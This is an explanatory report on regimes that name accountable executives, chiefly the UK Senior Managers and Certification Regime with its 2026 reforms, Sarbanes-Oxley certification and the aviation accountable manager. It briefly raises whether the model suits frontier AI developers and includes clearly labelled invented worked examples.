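# Named accountable executives in finance and aviation, and whether the model suits AI developers

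## Why the law names individual executives

A named accountable executive is a senior person whom the law makes answerable for a defined part of what an organisation does. When a regulator finds a breach, it ordinarily fines the company, and anyone who also wants to hold an individual to account has to work out afterwards who decided what. A law that names an executive settles who must answer before anything has gone wrong.

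Three regimes apply this idea. In British finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) assigns responsibilities to senior people in banks, insurers and other firms. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its reports. Aviation rules require airlines, repair stations and other approved organisations to appoint an accountable manager. Legislators could apply the same idea to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At these companies, a decision to train or release a model also passes through many people.

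### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the underlying difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He argued that the two usual answers, blaming whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each person separately whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so of their own will, though officials can offer excuses on either point.

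The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of Thompson's problem. In what they call a responsibility void, several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, one manager might be responsible for selling a product to the wrong customers and another for overcharging them, while nobody is responsible for the scandal as a whole.

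The financial crisis of 2008 fits both descriptions. *Democratic Responsibility*, a book from the University of Notre Dame Press, discusses The Economist's verdict that a great many people, including "hundreds of thousands of homeowners" who had borrowed too much, caused the crisis through poor decisions. According to the book, this verdict is right but offers little moral clarity.

In Britain the question became political. Taxpayers' cash support for failing banks had peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. Then regulators found that banks had been manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate used to set payments on loans and other contracts around the world. In July 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards to examine professional standards in banking. It had ten members from both Houses and was chaired by the Conservative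 MP Andrew Tyrie. It published its final report, *Changing banking for good*, in June 2013.

The Commission found that senior bankers had relied on two excuses. The main one was ignorance, which the Commission thought was sometimes deliberate. In its account, executives realised that ignorance would protect them from penalties, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they could not claim ignorance, they said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was squarely to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

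The two excuses match Thompson's two questions fairly well. A banker who pleads ignorance denies having willed the outcome, and one who points to the committee denies having caused it in any way that matters. Thompson attributes the problem of many hands to the complexity of modern government. The Commission added a motive: bank executives who expect to escape punishment for what they did not see have a reason to keep responsibility unclear and stay away from the front line.

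The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn cited two features of large banks as reasons why regulators had struggled to pinpoint responsibility for breaches: committee decisions and matrix structures, in which staff report to more than one boss. As a result, public censure took odd forms. Sir Fred Goodwin of Royal Bank of Scotland and Sir James Crosby of HBOS, who had led banks that failed, lost their knighthoods.

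The Commission worked largely from testimony, much of it from bankers explaining themselves after a disaster. This is good evidence that executives used the excuses, but weaker evidence that the losses would have been smaller without them. The Commission was modest on this point, writing that its proposals for individuals could not resolve the problems of banking standards, though "they can make a contribution".

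### Responsible, answerable, at fault, liable

The word "responsible" can mean several things that the law distinguishes. Suppose a repair station returns an aircraft to service with a part wrongly fitted. The mechanic assigned to fit the part was responsible for the task. The station's accountable manager may never have gone near the aircraft but is answerable for the mistake, which means the aviation authority can require that manager to explain how the station let it through and what will change.

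Moral fault is separate and depends on what each person knew and could have done. A mechanic who followed a misprinted manual may bear none, while a manager who cut the inspection budget after a warning may bear a great deal. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or an order to pay damages. It exists only where a law creates it, so it can fall on people who bear no moral fault and not on some who do.

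Under the US rules for repair stations, an accountable manager answers to the regulator but is not personally liable merely for holding the title. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring such a manager, commenters worried that whoever held the post would be personally liable for business decisions. The FAA's final rule, *Repair Stations* (2001), kept the post. The agency had concluded that each station needed one individual responsible for following the regulations, but it explained that it had not intended to impose personal liability for the station's operations. British senior managers are more exposed, since regulators can fine or ban them if a breach occurs in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A US chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

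These distinctions partly address Thompson's objection to assigning responsibility by rank, which seems to apply to any law that names the person at the top. A law can use rank only to decide who must answer, and determine fault through a separate inquiry into what that person knew and did. The objection still applies in full if there is no real inquiry and punishment follows automatically from the job title.

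### Where the three regimes came from

The British regime grew out of the Commission's report, which proposed that banks assign their key responsibilities to specific individuals who knew of them and had formally accepted them. Banks could still decide things by committee and delegate tasks, but the Commission wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* endorsed the principle that delegation, though necessary in a large organisation, must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people. Parliament legislated, and the regime began for banks in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) records its extension to all insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms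 a year later. The regime covers chief executives and heads of finance and operations, along with some non-executives, such as the chairs of boards and of audit, risk and remuneration committees. Each has a statement of the responsibilities they answer for. The PRA, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, shares enforcement with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave.

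Sarbanes-Oxley was a response to accounting fraud. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in July 2002, both after hiding the true state of their finances from investors. Congress passed the Act within days of WorldCom's filing. Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, trace the Act back to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of the 1970s, which followed financial wrongdoing at the aircraft maker Lockheed and elsewhere. That earlier law required corporations to keep accurate records and a system of internal accounting controls. The 2002 Act went further by making chief executives personally accountable. Its signature requirement covers the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission.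 The Commission enforces the requirement through civil proceedings, and the Justice Department can prosecute officers who knowingly sign a false statement.

The accountable manager came in with the harmonisation of European aviation rules, not after a comparable scandal. National regulators worked together through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which wrote common codes called Joint Aviation Requirements. In December 1991, the European Community adopted *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3922/91* to harmonise its own technical rules on the basis of those codes. The code for maintenance organisations was JAR-145. Williams (1999), then the JAA's maintenance director, wrote in *JAR-145* that the code was first published in 1991 and that its "Accountable Manager" was the chief executive of the repair station. By then the JAA had amended the code six times, and Williams did not specify which version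 introduced the term, so it entered JAR-145 sometime between 1991 and February 1999. Sources also disagree about when the code took effect. Sassofia (2012), a training company, gives January 1992, while FlightGlobal's *Approval of Maintenance Organisations* gives January 1994.

The idea spread from Europe. The FAA proposed its own definition of an accountable manager in June 1999 and adopted one in August 2001, noting that the term matched European usage. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for its member states to put into national law, followed with a broader requirement. From January 2009, ICAO's *Amendment No. 30 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2006) required states to make airlines and maintenance organisations run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and acting on them.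 The system had to include "a direct accountability for safety on the part of senior management". That wording would fit a whole executive team, but ICAO's guidance uses the narrower term "accountable executive", meaning a single identifiable person.

In 2013 ICAO gathered its safety management standards into one document, Annex 19, *Safety Management* (2013). They apply to airlines, maintenance firms, flying schools, aircraft designers and manufacturers, air traffic services and airports. The latest revision, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), extends them to certain drone operators and heliports from 26 November 2026. National authorities such as the FAA and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority approve and inspect organisations and can suspend or withdraw their approval, whereas ICAO cannot discipline a company itself.

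"Certification" has a different meaning in each of these regimes. In the UK, firms certify certain staff below senior manager by assessing each year whether they are fit for their roles. The regulators do not approve these staff individually. In the US, certification under Sarbanes-Oxley means that an executive signs a statement about the company's reports and controls. In aviation, a "certificated" repair station is one that holds the FAA's permission to operate.

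### How naming a person is supposed to change conduct

The theory behind all three regimes is that conduct will improve if a named executive has a clear assignment, has enough authority to act on it, knows the standard beforehand, and believes that failing to meet it will have consequences. Putting a name on a form changes nothing by itself.

Assigning a duty to a named executive gives that person a reason to find out what is happening. An executive whose listed duties include the bank's lending controls is no longer protected by not knowing about them, because finding out is part of the job. For this reason the Commission wanted each responsibility to belong to one person wherever possible, and would have allowed sharing only for duties common to everyone in a role, such as non-executive director.

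Making an executive responsible is fair and useful only if that executive has authority. Someone who answers for safety but cannot spend money or stop work can do little to improve it. The Commission asked that formal responsibilities match "the realities of power and influence within a bank", and that no senior person report to anyone in the UK organisation who was outside the regime. Aviation regulators reached a similar view. The JAA placed responsibility on the chief executive, Williams wrote, because the chief executive decides both how much business a repair station takes on and how far it complies with the rules. Under the current US definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the accountable manager "is responsible for and has the authority over" the station's regulated work.

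An executive who knows the standard knows what to do day to day, before any investigation. Without a known standard, a regulator must either excuse the executive after a failure or judge them by hindsight, and both options are bad. The penalty must also be likely enough to matter, however severe it is, because an executive who has never heard of anyone losing a job or a licence will reasonably discount even a prison term. It can fall on the business instead of the individual. Williams thought that making the chief executive responsible made it easier to withdraw a non-compliant station's certificate, which threatens the whole business.

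If one part of an accountability system fails, the others weaken. The best example is the Approved Persons Regime, which the SM&CR replaced in British banks. Under that regime, regulators vetted people before they took up certain posts. The Commission called it "a complex and confused mess". It did not adequately define what each individual was responsible for or set clear expectations for people in key roles. Regulators could already fine and ban people, but without defined responsibilities they could seldom show that a particular executive had failed in one, so cases against senior bankers were rare. Executives therefore still had good reason to avoid learning about problems.

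A person who is given responsibility without authority, typically a compliance or safety officer, becomes a scapegoat for decisions that more powerful colleagues made. Capable people then learn to refuse the job. When penalties are heavy and the standard is vague, executives have a reason to build up a paper record of their own diligence, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

This is a theory about incentives, and the regimes' designers had little data to test it. Williams offered one observation from the JAA's experience, that standards improved whenever the chief executive took an active interest in the repair station's certificate. He gave no figures, and the chief executives who took an interest may well have been running better stations already.

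## Assigning responsibilities in advance: the UK senior managers regime

Under the Approved Persons Regime, British regulators vetted bankers without a clear record of what each one would run. The SM&CR requires that record before the person starts. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets out its core duties, and the FCA and PRA add the detail in their rulebooks. The fullest version applies to banks, insurers, and the largest and most complex of the firms that the FCA supervises alone, which it calls "enhanced" firms. A small mortgage broker has much less to prepare.

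### Who answers for what

The regulators keep a list of senior management functions, the roles whose holders count as senior managers. Under the Act, they can list a role if its holder manages a part of the firm's regulated business that could have serious consequences for the firm or for others in the UK. A bank's list includes the chief executive, the chair, and the heads of finance, operations, risk, internal audit, compliance and its largest business areas.

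The list also covers executives at a parent company who have significant influence over the UK bank. They perform the "group entity" function and need approval too. Firms have to identify these executives themselves, but according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regulator may also identify them, and the firm should then apply for their approval without delay.

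Job titles are a poor guide to duties, since one bank's head of operations may run its technology and another's may not. The regulators therefore publish a second list, of prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must assign a senior manager to each one that applies to it. These responsibilities include preventing financial crime, managing capital, meeting the rules on outsourcing and keeping the SM&CR paperwork in order. Non-executives hold a few, such as protecting the independence of the internal auditors. The FCA also requires banks and enhanced firms to give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity, business area and management function, even if it appears on no list. Two people can share a responsibility for a good reason, such as a job share, but each then answers for all of it.

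Each senior manager's statement of responsibilities is a form that records the person's function, the prescribed responsibilities that go with it and anything else the person runs. The firm sends it to the regulator with the application for approval and prepares a new version when the responsibilities change significantly. Regulators expect the statement to be clear on its own. Supervisors use it to judge whether a candidate suits the job, and later to know whom to call about a problem. After a breach, investigators use it as their first evidence of whose area the breach occurred in.

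The statements can all be accurate and still leave out a duty, so the bank must also draw up a management responsibilities map, a single document covering the whole firm. It shows reporting lines, committees and their members, links to any parent company, and how the bank has divided responsibilities among its senior managers. A supervisor can compare the statements with the map to look for duties assigned to nobody or to two people. When a senior manager leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed to do the job, in practice usually through a handover note about unfinished work and known risks.

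### Approving the person

A firm must get a regulator's approval before a senior manager's appointment takes effect. The firm first assesses whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty and reputation, competence, and personal financial soundness. The regulator then judges the same points itself. At a bank, the PRA decides on most of the top roles, with the FCA's consent.

The Act gives the regulators three months to decide. They usually take less, and the PRA cut its median time from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. However, Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, complain that the statutory clock starts only when an application is "complete", and that both regulators have used this to give themselves more time. They are writing about regulatory applications in general, especially those from firms seeking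 licences. If the same is true of applications for senior managers, a candidate can wait longer than the official timetable.

Regulators can approve someone for a limited period or on conditions, which would suit an interim appointment or a candidate with a gap in experience, but they seldom do. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says this is because a regulator that imposes a condition must issue formal warning and decision notices, which can stigmatise the candidate or the firm.

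The firm must also collect regulatory references from everyone who employed the candidate in the previous six years. Ordinary job references in Britain often confirm little more than dates and a job title. A regulatory reference follows a set template, and the former employer must disclose any breaches of the conduct rules, any resulting discipline and any finding that the person was not fit and proper. If the former employer later discovers misconduct that would have belonged in the reference, it must send a correction. The requirement is meant to stop someone dismissed by one bank from starting afresh at another.

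An employee can try to avoid a bad reference by resigning before an investigation ends. *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, says that if an employee left before disciplinary measures were concluded, the former employer should consider whether to include the details. This leaves the choice to the former employer, which may worry that the employee will sue.

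### Everyone below the senior managers

Staff certification applies to people below senior manager level whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. They typically include traders, mortgage advisers and managers of important units. The firm applies the "fit and proper" test to them each year and certifies those who pass. It also reports their details for a public directory and must obtain regulatory references before certifying a new recruit.

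The conduct rules apply more widely than the rest of the regime, covering almost all staff except those in ancillary jobs such as catering and cleaning. Employees must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, be open with regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and keep it within the law, delegate only to suitable people and oversee them, and tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. Firms have to train staff in the rules and notify regulators when they discipline someone for a breach.

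### An example: moving customer accounts to a new system

Suppose a bank plans to move two million customers' accounts from an old computer system to a new one run by an outside supplier. Engineers will copy the data over a weekend. If the move goes badly, customers will be unable to access their money on Monday morning. The bank, the people and the division of work below are invented.

| Senior manager | Function | Part in the move |
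|---|---|---|
| Clare Walsh | Chief executive | The final decision to go ahead, after the board has considered it |
| Sanjay Mehta | Chief operations | Technology: preparing, testing and switching over to the new system |
| Ruth Lowe | Chief finance | Outsourcing: choosing the supplier and checking its work |
| Tom Grant | Chief risk | Independent challenge: telling the board what could go wrong |
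| Helen Price | Head of retail banking | Customers: branches, call centres and complaints |

People below this level will do most of the work. Mehta might delegate the testing to a programme director, who would probably need a certificate. The engineers under that director might be subject only to the conduct rules. Mehta still answers for the testing. If the move fails and the bank has broken a rule in his area, the regulators will ask whether he took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

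A gap could appear at the supplier's data centres. Mehta's team tests the software and Lowe's team checks that the supplier keeps to its contract, but someone also has to establish that the data centres can cope with hundreds of thousands of customers logging in at once. Mehta may regard this as the supplier's job, and therefore Lowe's to check, while Lowe, an accountant, may regard it as a technical question for Mehta. The FCA's catch-all rule requires an owner for every activity, but somebody has to notice the activity first. A map that the bank drew up before the project would look complete because it would show an owner for technology and an owner for outsourcing.

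An overlap could cause similar trouble. If Mehta's statement and Price's both include preparing customers for the change, each may assume that the other has hired extra call centre staff. Grant's role can also become unclear. If his risk team helps design the tests, he will be challenging his own work, and the board will lose its independent view.

If the bank belongs to a foreign group, the group's head of technology may have set the date of the move from abroad. Walsh would then answer for a decision she did not really make. The group entity function exists so that regulators can bring the person with the real influence into the regime.

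The bank could close the gap over the data centres by adding one sentence to Mehta's statement before the weekend of the move. Preparing the documents helps mainly by giving Mehta and Lowe a reason to discuss the gap early. If the compliance department reuses last year's wording, the two may never discuss it.

### Australia, Ireland and Singapore

Several other countries have adopted similar systems, which differ most in what an executive can lose. Australia began with banks in 2018 and replaced that scheme with the Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023, which applied to banks from March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees a year later. Firms register their "accountable persons" with the regulators, and larger firms also file accountability statements and a map. A firm must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus and other variable pay for at least four years, unless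 the amount is small, and must reduce that pay if the person fails in an accountability obligation. Under these rules, an executive in Mehta's position could lose part of his bonus years after a failed move, even if no regulator had fined him. The regulators can also disqualify people.

Ireland's regime is the closest to the British one. The Central Bank of Ireland already approved people for senior posts. The Central Bank (Individual Accountability Framework) Act 2023 added conduct standards and a duty on senior people to take reasonable steps, and the rules made under it require statements of responsibilities and a map of who is responsible for what. The duties for executives at banks, most insurers and some investment firms began in July 2024, and those for non-executive directors followed a year later. Previously, the Central Bank had to prove a breach by the firm before it could penalise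 an individual who took part in it. Under the Act, it can pursue individuals directly for breaching their own duties.

Singapore relies on guidelines. Since September 2021 the Monetary Authority of Singapore has expected financial firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions, make their duties clear and check that they are fit for the role. It expects similar checks on other staff who can expose the firm to serious risk. Ignoring the guidelines is not an offence, but the Authority takes it into account when assessing how risky a firm is. Firms with few staff have more freedom in how they meet these expectations.

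### The rule changes of April 2026

Britain is now making its own regime lighter. In July 2025 the government, the FCA and the PRA set a shared aim of halving the burden that the SM&CR places on firms while keeping individual accountability. Much of the regime is set out in the 2000 Act, which only Parliament can change, so the regulators began by changing their own rules. Most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026.

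A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager can fill the post for 12 weeks without approval. Previously the regulators had to receive and decide an application for a permanent successor within that period. Now the firm has 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and the regulators have up to three more months to decide. The PRA also applied the senior manager conduct rules to stand-ins. Several firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks, but the PRA refused, arguing that gaps in accountability could undermine firms' safety and that a longer period might come to seem normal.

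If Mehta fell ill a month before the accounts moved, a stand-in no regulator had approved could therefore be in charge of the technology on the day. The conduct rules would still apply to the stand-in, but the PRA says it considers how long someone has been in a role when judging what steps were reasonable.

Firms can also now send the PRA updated statements and maps, which show who is responsible for what, within a six-month window instead of each time something changes, and they need to send only the latest version. This saves work, but the PRA's copy could be months out of date. If the bank moved responsibility for outsourcing from Lowe to Mehta and then to Price within one window, the PRA might receive only the version naming Price. Investigators would then have to rely on the bank's own records to find out who was responsible on the day of a failure.

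The PRA also dropped the criminal record check for a senior manager who moves to another senior management function in the same group, even with a gap of up to a month between the roles. The FCA raised some of the size thresholds for enhanced firms by 30% from 10 July 2026, so that fewer firms would face the fullest requirements. From the same date, firms no longer have to certify one person several times for overlapping functions, according to *FCA confirms SM&CR Certification Regime update* (2026), a notice from the BVRLA, the vehicle rental industry's trade body.

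### The plan to end statutory certification

The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. In April 2026 the Treasury confirmed it would remove staff certification, including the yearly reassessment, from the 2000 Act and let the regulators decide what should replace it. A significant majority of the 58 responses to its consultation favoured removal. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year, which took up the time of personnel departments, compliance officers and line managers. Several respondents said the certificate had become "a formality" that added little to what firms already recorded.

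Most of the organisations the Treasury listed as respondents were financial firms and their trade bodies, which pay for certification and had an interest in ending it. The Financial Services Consumer Panel was the only consumer body on the list. A small minority defended certification, arguing that it spreads a sense of personal accountability below the senior managers and that standards could diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms. The consultation is good evidence that certification is expensive and irritating. But neither side's case, as the Treasury summarised it, included figures on whether certified staff behave better, so the consultation is much weaker evidence that certification achieves nothing.

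The Treasury also plans to repeal the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities. Respondents complained of having to update statements for minor or temporary changes, such as interim cover or a new reporting line, but some warned that the legal requirements helped stop firms diluting responsibilities through loose internal arrangements. This repeal has drawn less attention than the end of certification, but the statements are more central to the regime. A bank could stop issuing certificates to its traders and still know which executive answers for trading. If the statements became vague or out of date, the problem that defeated the Approved Persons Regime could return. The FCA and PRA would keep the power to require statements, so much depends on the rules they write.

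The regulators would also gain the power to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The firm would assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator. The appointee would have the same accountability as any other senior manager, and the regulators could still require prior approval at particular firms. Separately, the Treasury proposed cutting the legal deadline for deciding applications from three months to two. It also wants firms to be able to apply for time-limited or conditional approval themselves, which would avoid the formal notices that make such approvals rare.

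### The October 2026 consultations

The FCA and PRA opened consultations on how to use these powers on 22 October 2026. Their announcement, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026), promised that the number of roles facing enhanced checks would "fall significantly". EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), a press report, describes the proposals. These 139,000 or so people perform about 261,000 certification functions. Their employers would no longer certify them but would still have to check that they were competent, suitable and meeting the conduct standards. Notification would replace approval for some senior roles at enhanced firms and at firms that both regulators supervise.

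Firms would also report less misconduct. For most staff below senior manager level, they would report a disciplinary case to the regulators only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. Firms had told the Treasury that they were reporting trivial breaches and did not know what the regulators did with the information.

EconoTimes gives these estimates from the FCA's cost-benefit analysis:

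| Item | FCA estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly saving for firms | £229.9 million, about 53% of their SM&CR compliance costs |
| One-off cost of the change | £61.7 million |
| Net present value over ten years | £1.91 billion |

The first row implies that the regime now costs firms roughly £430 million a year. On these figures, the savings would cover the one-off cost of the change in under four months. The net present value is the total benefit after costs, with later years counting for less. It roughly equals ten years of the projected savings, discounted at 3.5% a year, minus the one-off cost. It therefore seems to include nothing for harm that might follow from weaker checks, which would be very difficult to estimate. A single large scandal could cost customers and shareholders more than a year's savings.

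The FCA told firms that the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent problems, according to EconoTimes. It pointed to firms' continuing duties and the accountability of senior managers as safeguards. Lawyers warned that the move to notification could create openings for "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Some respondents to the Treasury had already described how a firm under pressure from its group headquarters might appoint someone unsuitable, with no outsider to object.

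Prior approval can work even when regulators refuse few candidates, because a firm that expects questions about a weak candidate may not put that person forward. If firms only had to notify the regulator, it would have to act against an executive who was already in the job. The Treasury says regulators could still intervene after an appointment, and the executive would remain personally accountable. That would rely less on vetting and more on punishment, so the safeguard would depend on regulators' willingness to pursue individuals. But a firm that chooses carefully gains little from waiting a month for a regulator to agree, and reserving approval for the most important roles would let regulators examine those more closely.

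The proposals depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). When UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) was last updated on 27 November, the bill had passed the Lords and was in the House of Commons, apparently at committee stage, with Royal Assent still to come. Even after Royal Assent, most of its provisions would start only on dates that the Treasury chooses, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*. The Treasury has promised to time the repeal of certification to match the replacement rules, to avoid a gap.

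Firms have until 22 January 2027 to respond to the consultations. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and to bring them into force in the second half. Until then, firms must continue to certify their staff every year. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance underwriters at Lloyd's of London, has called for faster implementation (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

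## Giving one person authority over money and safety: the aviation accountable manager

An aviation organisation puts one person, the accountable manager, in overall charge. Other managers run the technical work and answer to the accountable manager, who must have the authority to pay for it. British banks, by contrast, divide their work among several senior managers, and regulators look for gaps and overlaps in how it is divided.

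### What the rules require

Airlines, repair stations and aircraft manufacturers hold separate approvals, and each organisation needs an accountable manager. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the EU rules. Britain kept those rules when it left the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes the UK version, much of which has the same wording.

Under the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, an airline's accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out lawfully. The manager is also responsible for the management system, meaning the procedures and checks the airline uses to control safety.

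For repair stations, EASA's *Annex II (Part-145)* requires the accountable manager to have "corporate authority" over the financing and standard of maintenance. The manager must make sure that the station has the resources it needs, promote its safety policy and show a basic understanding of the regulation. EASA does not define corporate authority, but the link with finance makes it fairly clear that a manager who can ask for more mechanics but cannot hire them does not have it.

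Continuing-airworthiness organisations track the maintenance that each aircraft needs and arrange for repair stations to do it. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* describes their accountable manager in almost the same terms, but adds that if the organisation is also a licensed airline, the same person must be accountable manager of both. An executive with a financial interest in keeping aircraft flying is therefore also responsible for grounding them when maintenance is due.

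A manufacturer's accountable manager must ensure that all production meets the required standard and that the necessary resources are available and properly used. For makers of small aircraft, the UK CAA's *AMC-ELA No 1 to 21.A.145(c) Approval requirements* states that the manager should have enough power to control production, including the power to stop it.

### Why it is usually the chief executive

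The guidance that accompanies the regulations, including the UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*, says that the accountable manager is normally intended to be the chief executive, because a chief executive has overall responsibility for running the organisation and, in particular, for its finances. The regulations themselves do not require this. If a head of quality knows that a repair station needs two more inspectors, but the sales director wants the same money for something else, only someone senior to both can settle the matter.

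According to the same guidance, the accountable manager of a repair station does not necessarily need technical knowledge, because the station's exposition sets the maintenance standards. The exposition is a manual, approved by the regulator, that describes the station's work, who is in charge of it and which procedures they follow. An accountable manager who trained as an accountant does not have to judge whether a wing repair is sound, but must make sure the people who can judge it have enough time, staff and equipment.

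If the law required the accountable manager to be an engineer, many chief executives could not take the role, and companies would have to give it to someone with more technical knowledge and less power. But a non-technical executive may not recognise which of several funding requests is urgent. The UK CAA's guidance for manufacturers, *GM 21.A.145(c)(1) Approval requirements*, is stricter and expects the accountable manager to know enough to answer the regulator on major issues and to make the necessary improvements.

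A company can appoint someone other than the chief executive as accountable manager. A repair station that does so should show the regulator that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding for the planned work.

### The managers underneath

Nominated persons report to the accountable manager, directly or through other managers, and each runs a defined part of the work. Under EASA guidance, a large repair station should have one nominated person for base maintenance (major work in a hangar), another for line maintenance (quicker jobs between flights) and a third for the workshops that repair components. Every function must belong to one nominated person. That person and the accountable manager must both recognise this and be able to speak to each other directly, even if there are layers of management between them.

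Nominated persons are meant to have the technical knowledge that the accountable manager may lack. Each should have at least five years' relevant experience, two of them in aviation, plus an engineering degree or technician's qualification. Another two years' experience can substitute for the degree or qualification.

A separate compliance monitoring manager audits whether the station follows the regulations and its own procedures. This person cannot be one of the managers who run maintenance, and can go anywhere in the organisation and speak directly to the accountable manager. A base maintenance manager who is late returning an aircraft therefore cannot suppress an awkward audit finding. But the accountable manager appoints the compliance monitoring manager, who may find it harder to criticise the accountable manager's own budget. Catching problems with that budget depends more on the regulator's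 inspectors.

The safety manager runs the safety management system, which is used to find not only broken rules, as in compliance monitoring, but also what could go wrong when everyone follows the rules. ICAO's framework has four components. In the safety policy, which the accountable manager signs, the organisation states its commitments and promises resources. Risk management means finding hazards, assessing how likely and how serious their effects would be, and choosing controls. Safety assurance means checking whether the controls work, and safety promotion means training staff and explaining changes to them.

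Small firms cannot appoint a different person to each of these posts. A one-person repair station can hold an EU approval for certain light aircraft and components, with the owner serving as accountable manager, safety manager and engineer. An outside auditor must then visit at least twice a year, once without warning. In a firm with up to ten maintenance staff, two engineers can share the posts, as long as the one who audits the work does not also sign aircraft back into service.

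Giving one person two posts can remove the check that one post was meant to provide on the other. At Arlet Aviation, a US propeller repair station, the accountable manager was also the chief inspector. The FAA (2022) revoked the station's certificate after finding that it had skimped on maintenance and falsified the records.

### From a mechanic's report to a spending decision

Suppose that Ian Doyle, a mechanic on the night shift at a repair station, rechecks his work on an aircraft's landing gear and finds that he has not fully tightened a hydraulic fitting. He tightens it, and the aircraft leaves safely. EASA gives a very similar case as its example of a near miss. Doyle could keep quiet, but he files a report through the station's internal reporting scheme. (Doyle, the station and the figures below are invented.)

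People are more likely to report safety problems if they do not expect punishment. Annex 19, ICAO's standards on safety management, requires states to protect voluntary safety reports from use in disciplinary or court proceedings. States can make exceptions, for example where the facts suggest gross negligence.

The safety manager finds two similar reports from the past three months, both from nights with only one inspector on duty. She rates the risk as unlikely but severe, because a loose fitting could disable the landing gear. Larger firms often pass such a problem to a safety action group of managers, supervisors and operational staff. The UK CAA's *GM1 CAMO.A.200(a)(1) Management system* describes this kind of group for airworthiness organisations. This station's group proposes that a second person check every hydraulic fitting. The station needs more inspectors to do this, but the group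 has no money to hire them.

The accountable manager may also learn of the shortage another way. EASA expects each station to plan its staffing in working hours, and to tell the accountable manager and the compliance monitoring manager when any function falls more than 25% short in a calendar month. This station planned for four inspectors working 160 hours each, or 640 hours a month. One resigned in March, leaving 480 hours. The shortfall was exactly 25%, so the resignation alone did not trigger a report. In April another inspector was ill for a week, leaving 440 hours and a shortfall of 31%, which is above the threshold.

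Both problems now go to the safety review board. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.200(a)(1) Management system*, the accountable manager chairs the board and the nominated persons sit on it. UKFSC's *Organisational Structures*, a paper by a European industry working group, says the board should make sure the organisation allocates enough resources to achieve the safety performance it needs.

The board considers hiring two permanent inspectors, at a cost of £120,000 a year, or bringing in contractors. Contractors would be quicker, but under EASA guidance the station should directly employ at least half of the maintenance staff on any shift, unless the regulator permits a temporary exception. The night shift is already close to that limit. The board could also accept fewer aircraft at night, which would add nothing to wages but would lose a customer.

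The accountable manager approves the two posts and turns down some night work until the new inspectors start. The finance director may object, but cannot overrule the decision if the accountable manager really has corporate authority. Afterwards the safety manager checks that the station has made the changes, and auditors look for evidence of the second inspections. The board also watches for further reports of loose fittings, though fewer reports could mean either that fewer fittings are loose or that mechanics have stopped reporting them.

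The rules do not require the accountable manager to approve every request. ICAO requires each organisation to define which levels of management can decide that a risk is tolerable. If the accountable manager refuses to pay for the inspectors, the minutes will show who accepted the risk and what that person knew. Without such a system, a shift supervisor might accept the same risk every night by sending the aircraft out.

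### The international standard and the US rules

A state whose national rules differ from Annex 19 must notify ICAO of the differences. The latest amendment to Annex 19 applies from 26 November 2026, but ICAO expects organisations to need one or two years to update their systems.

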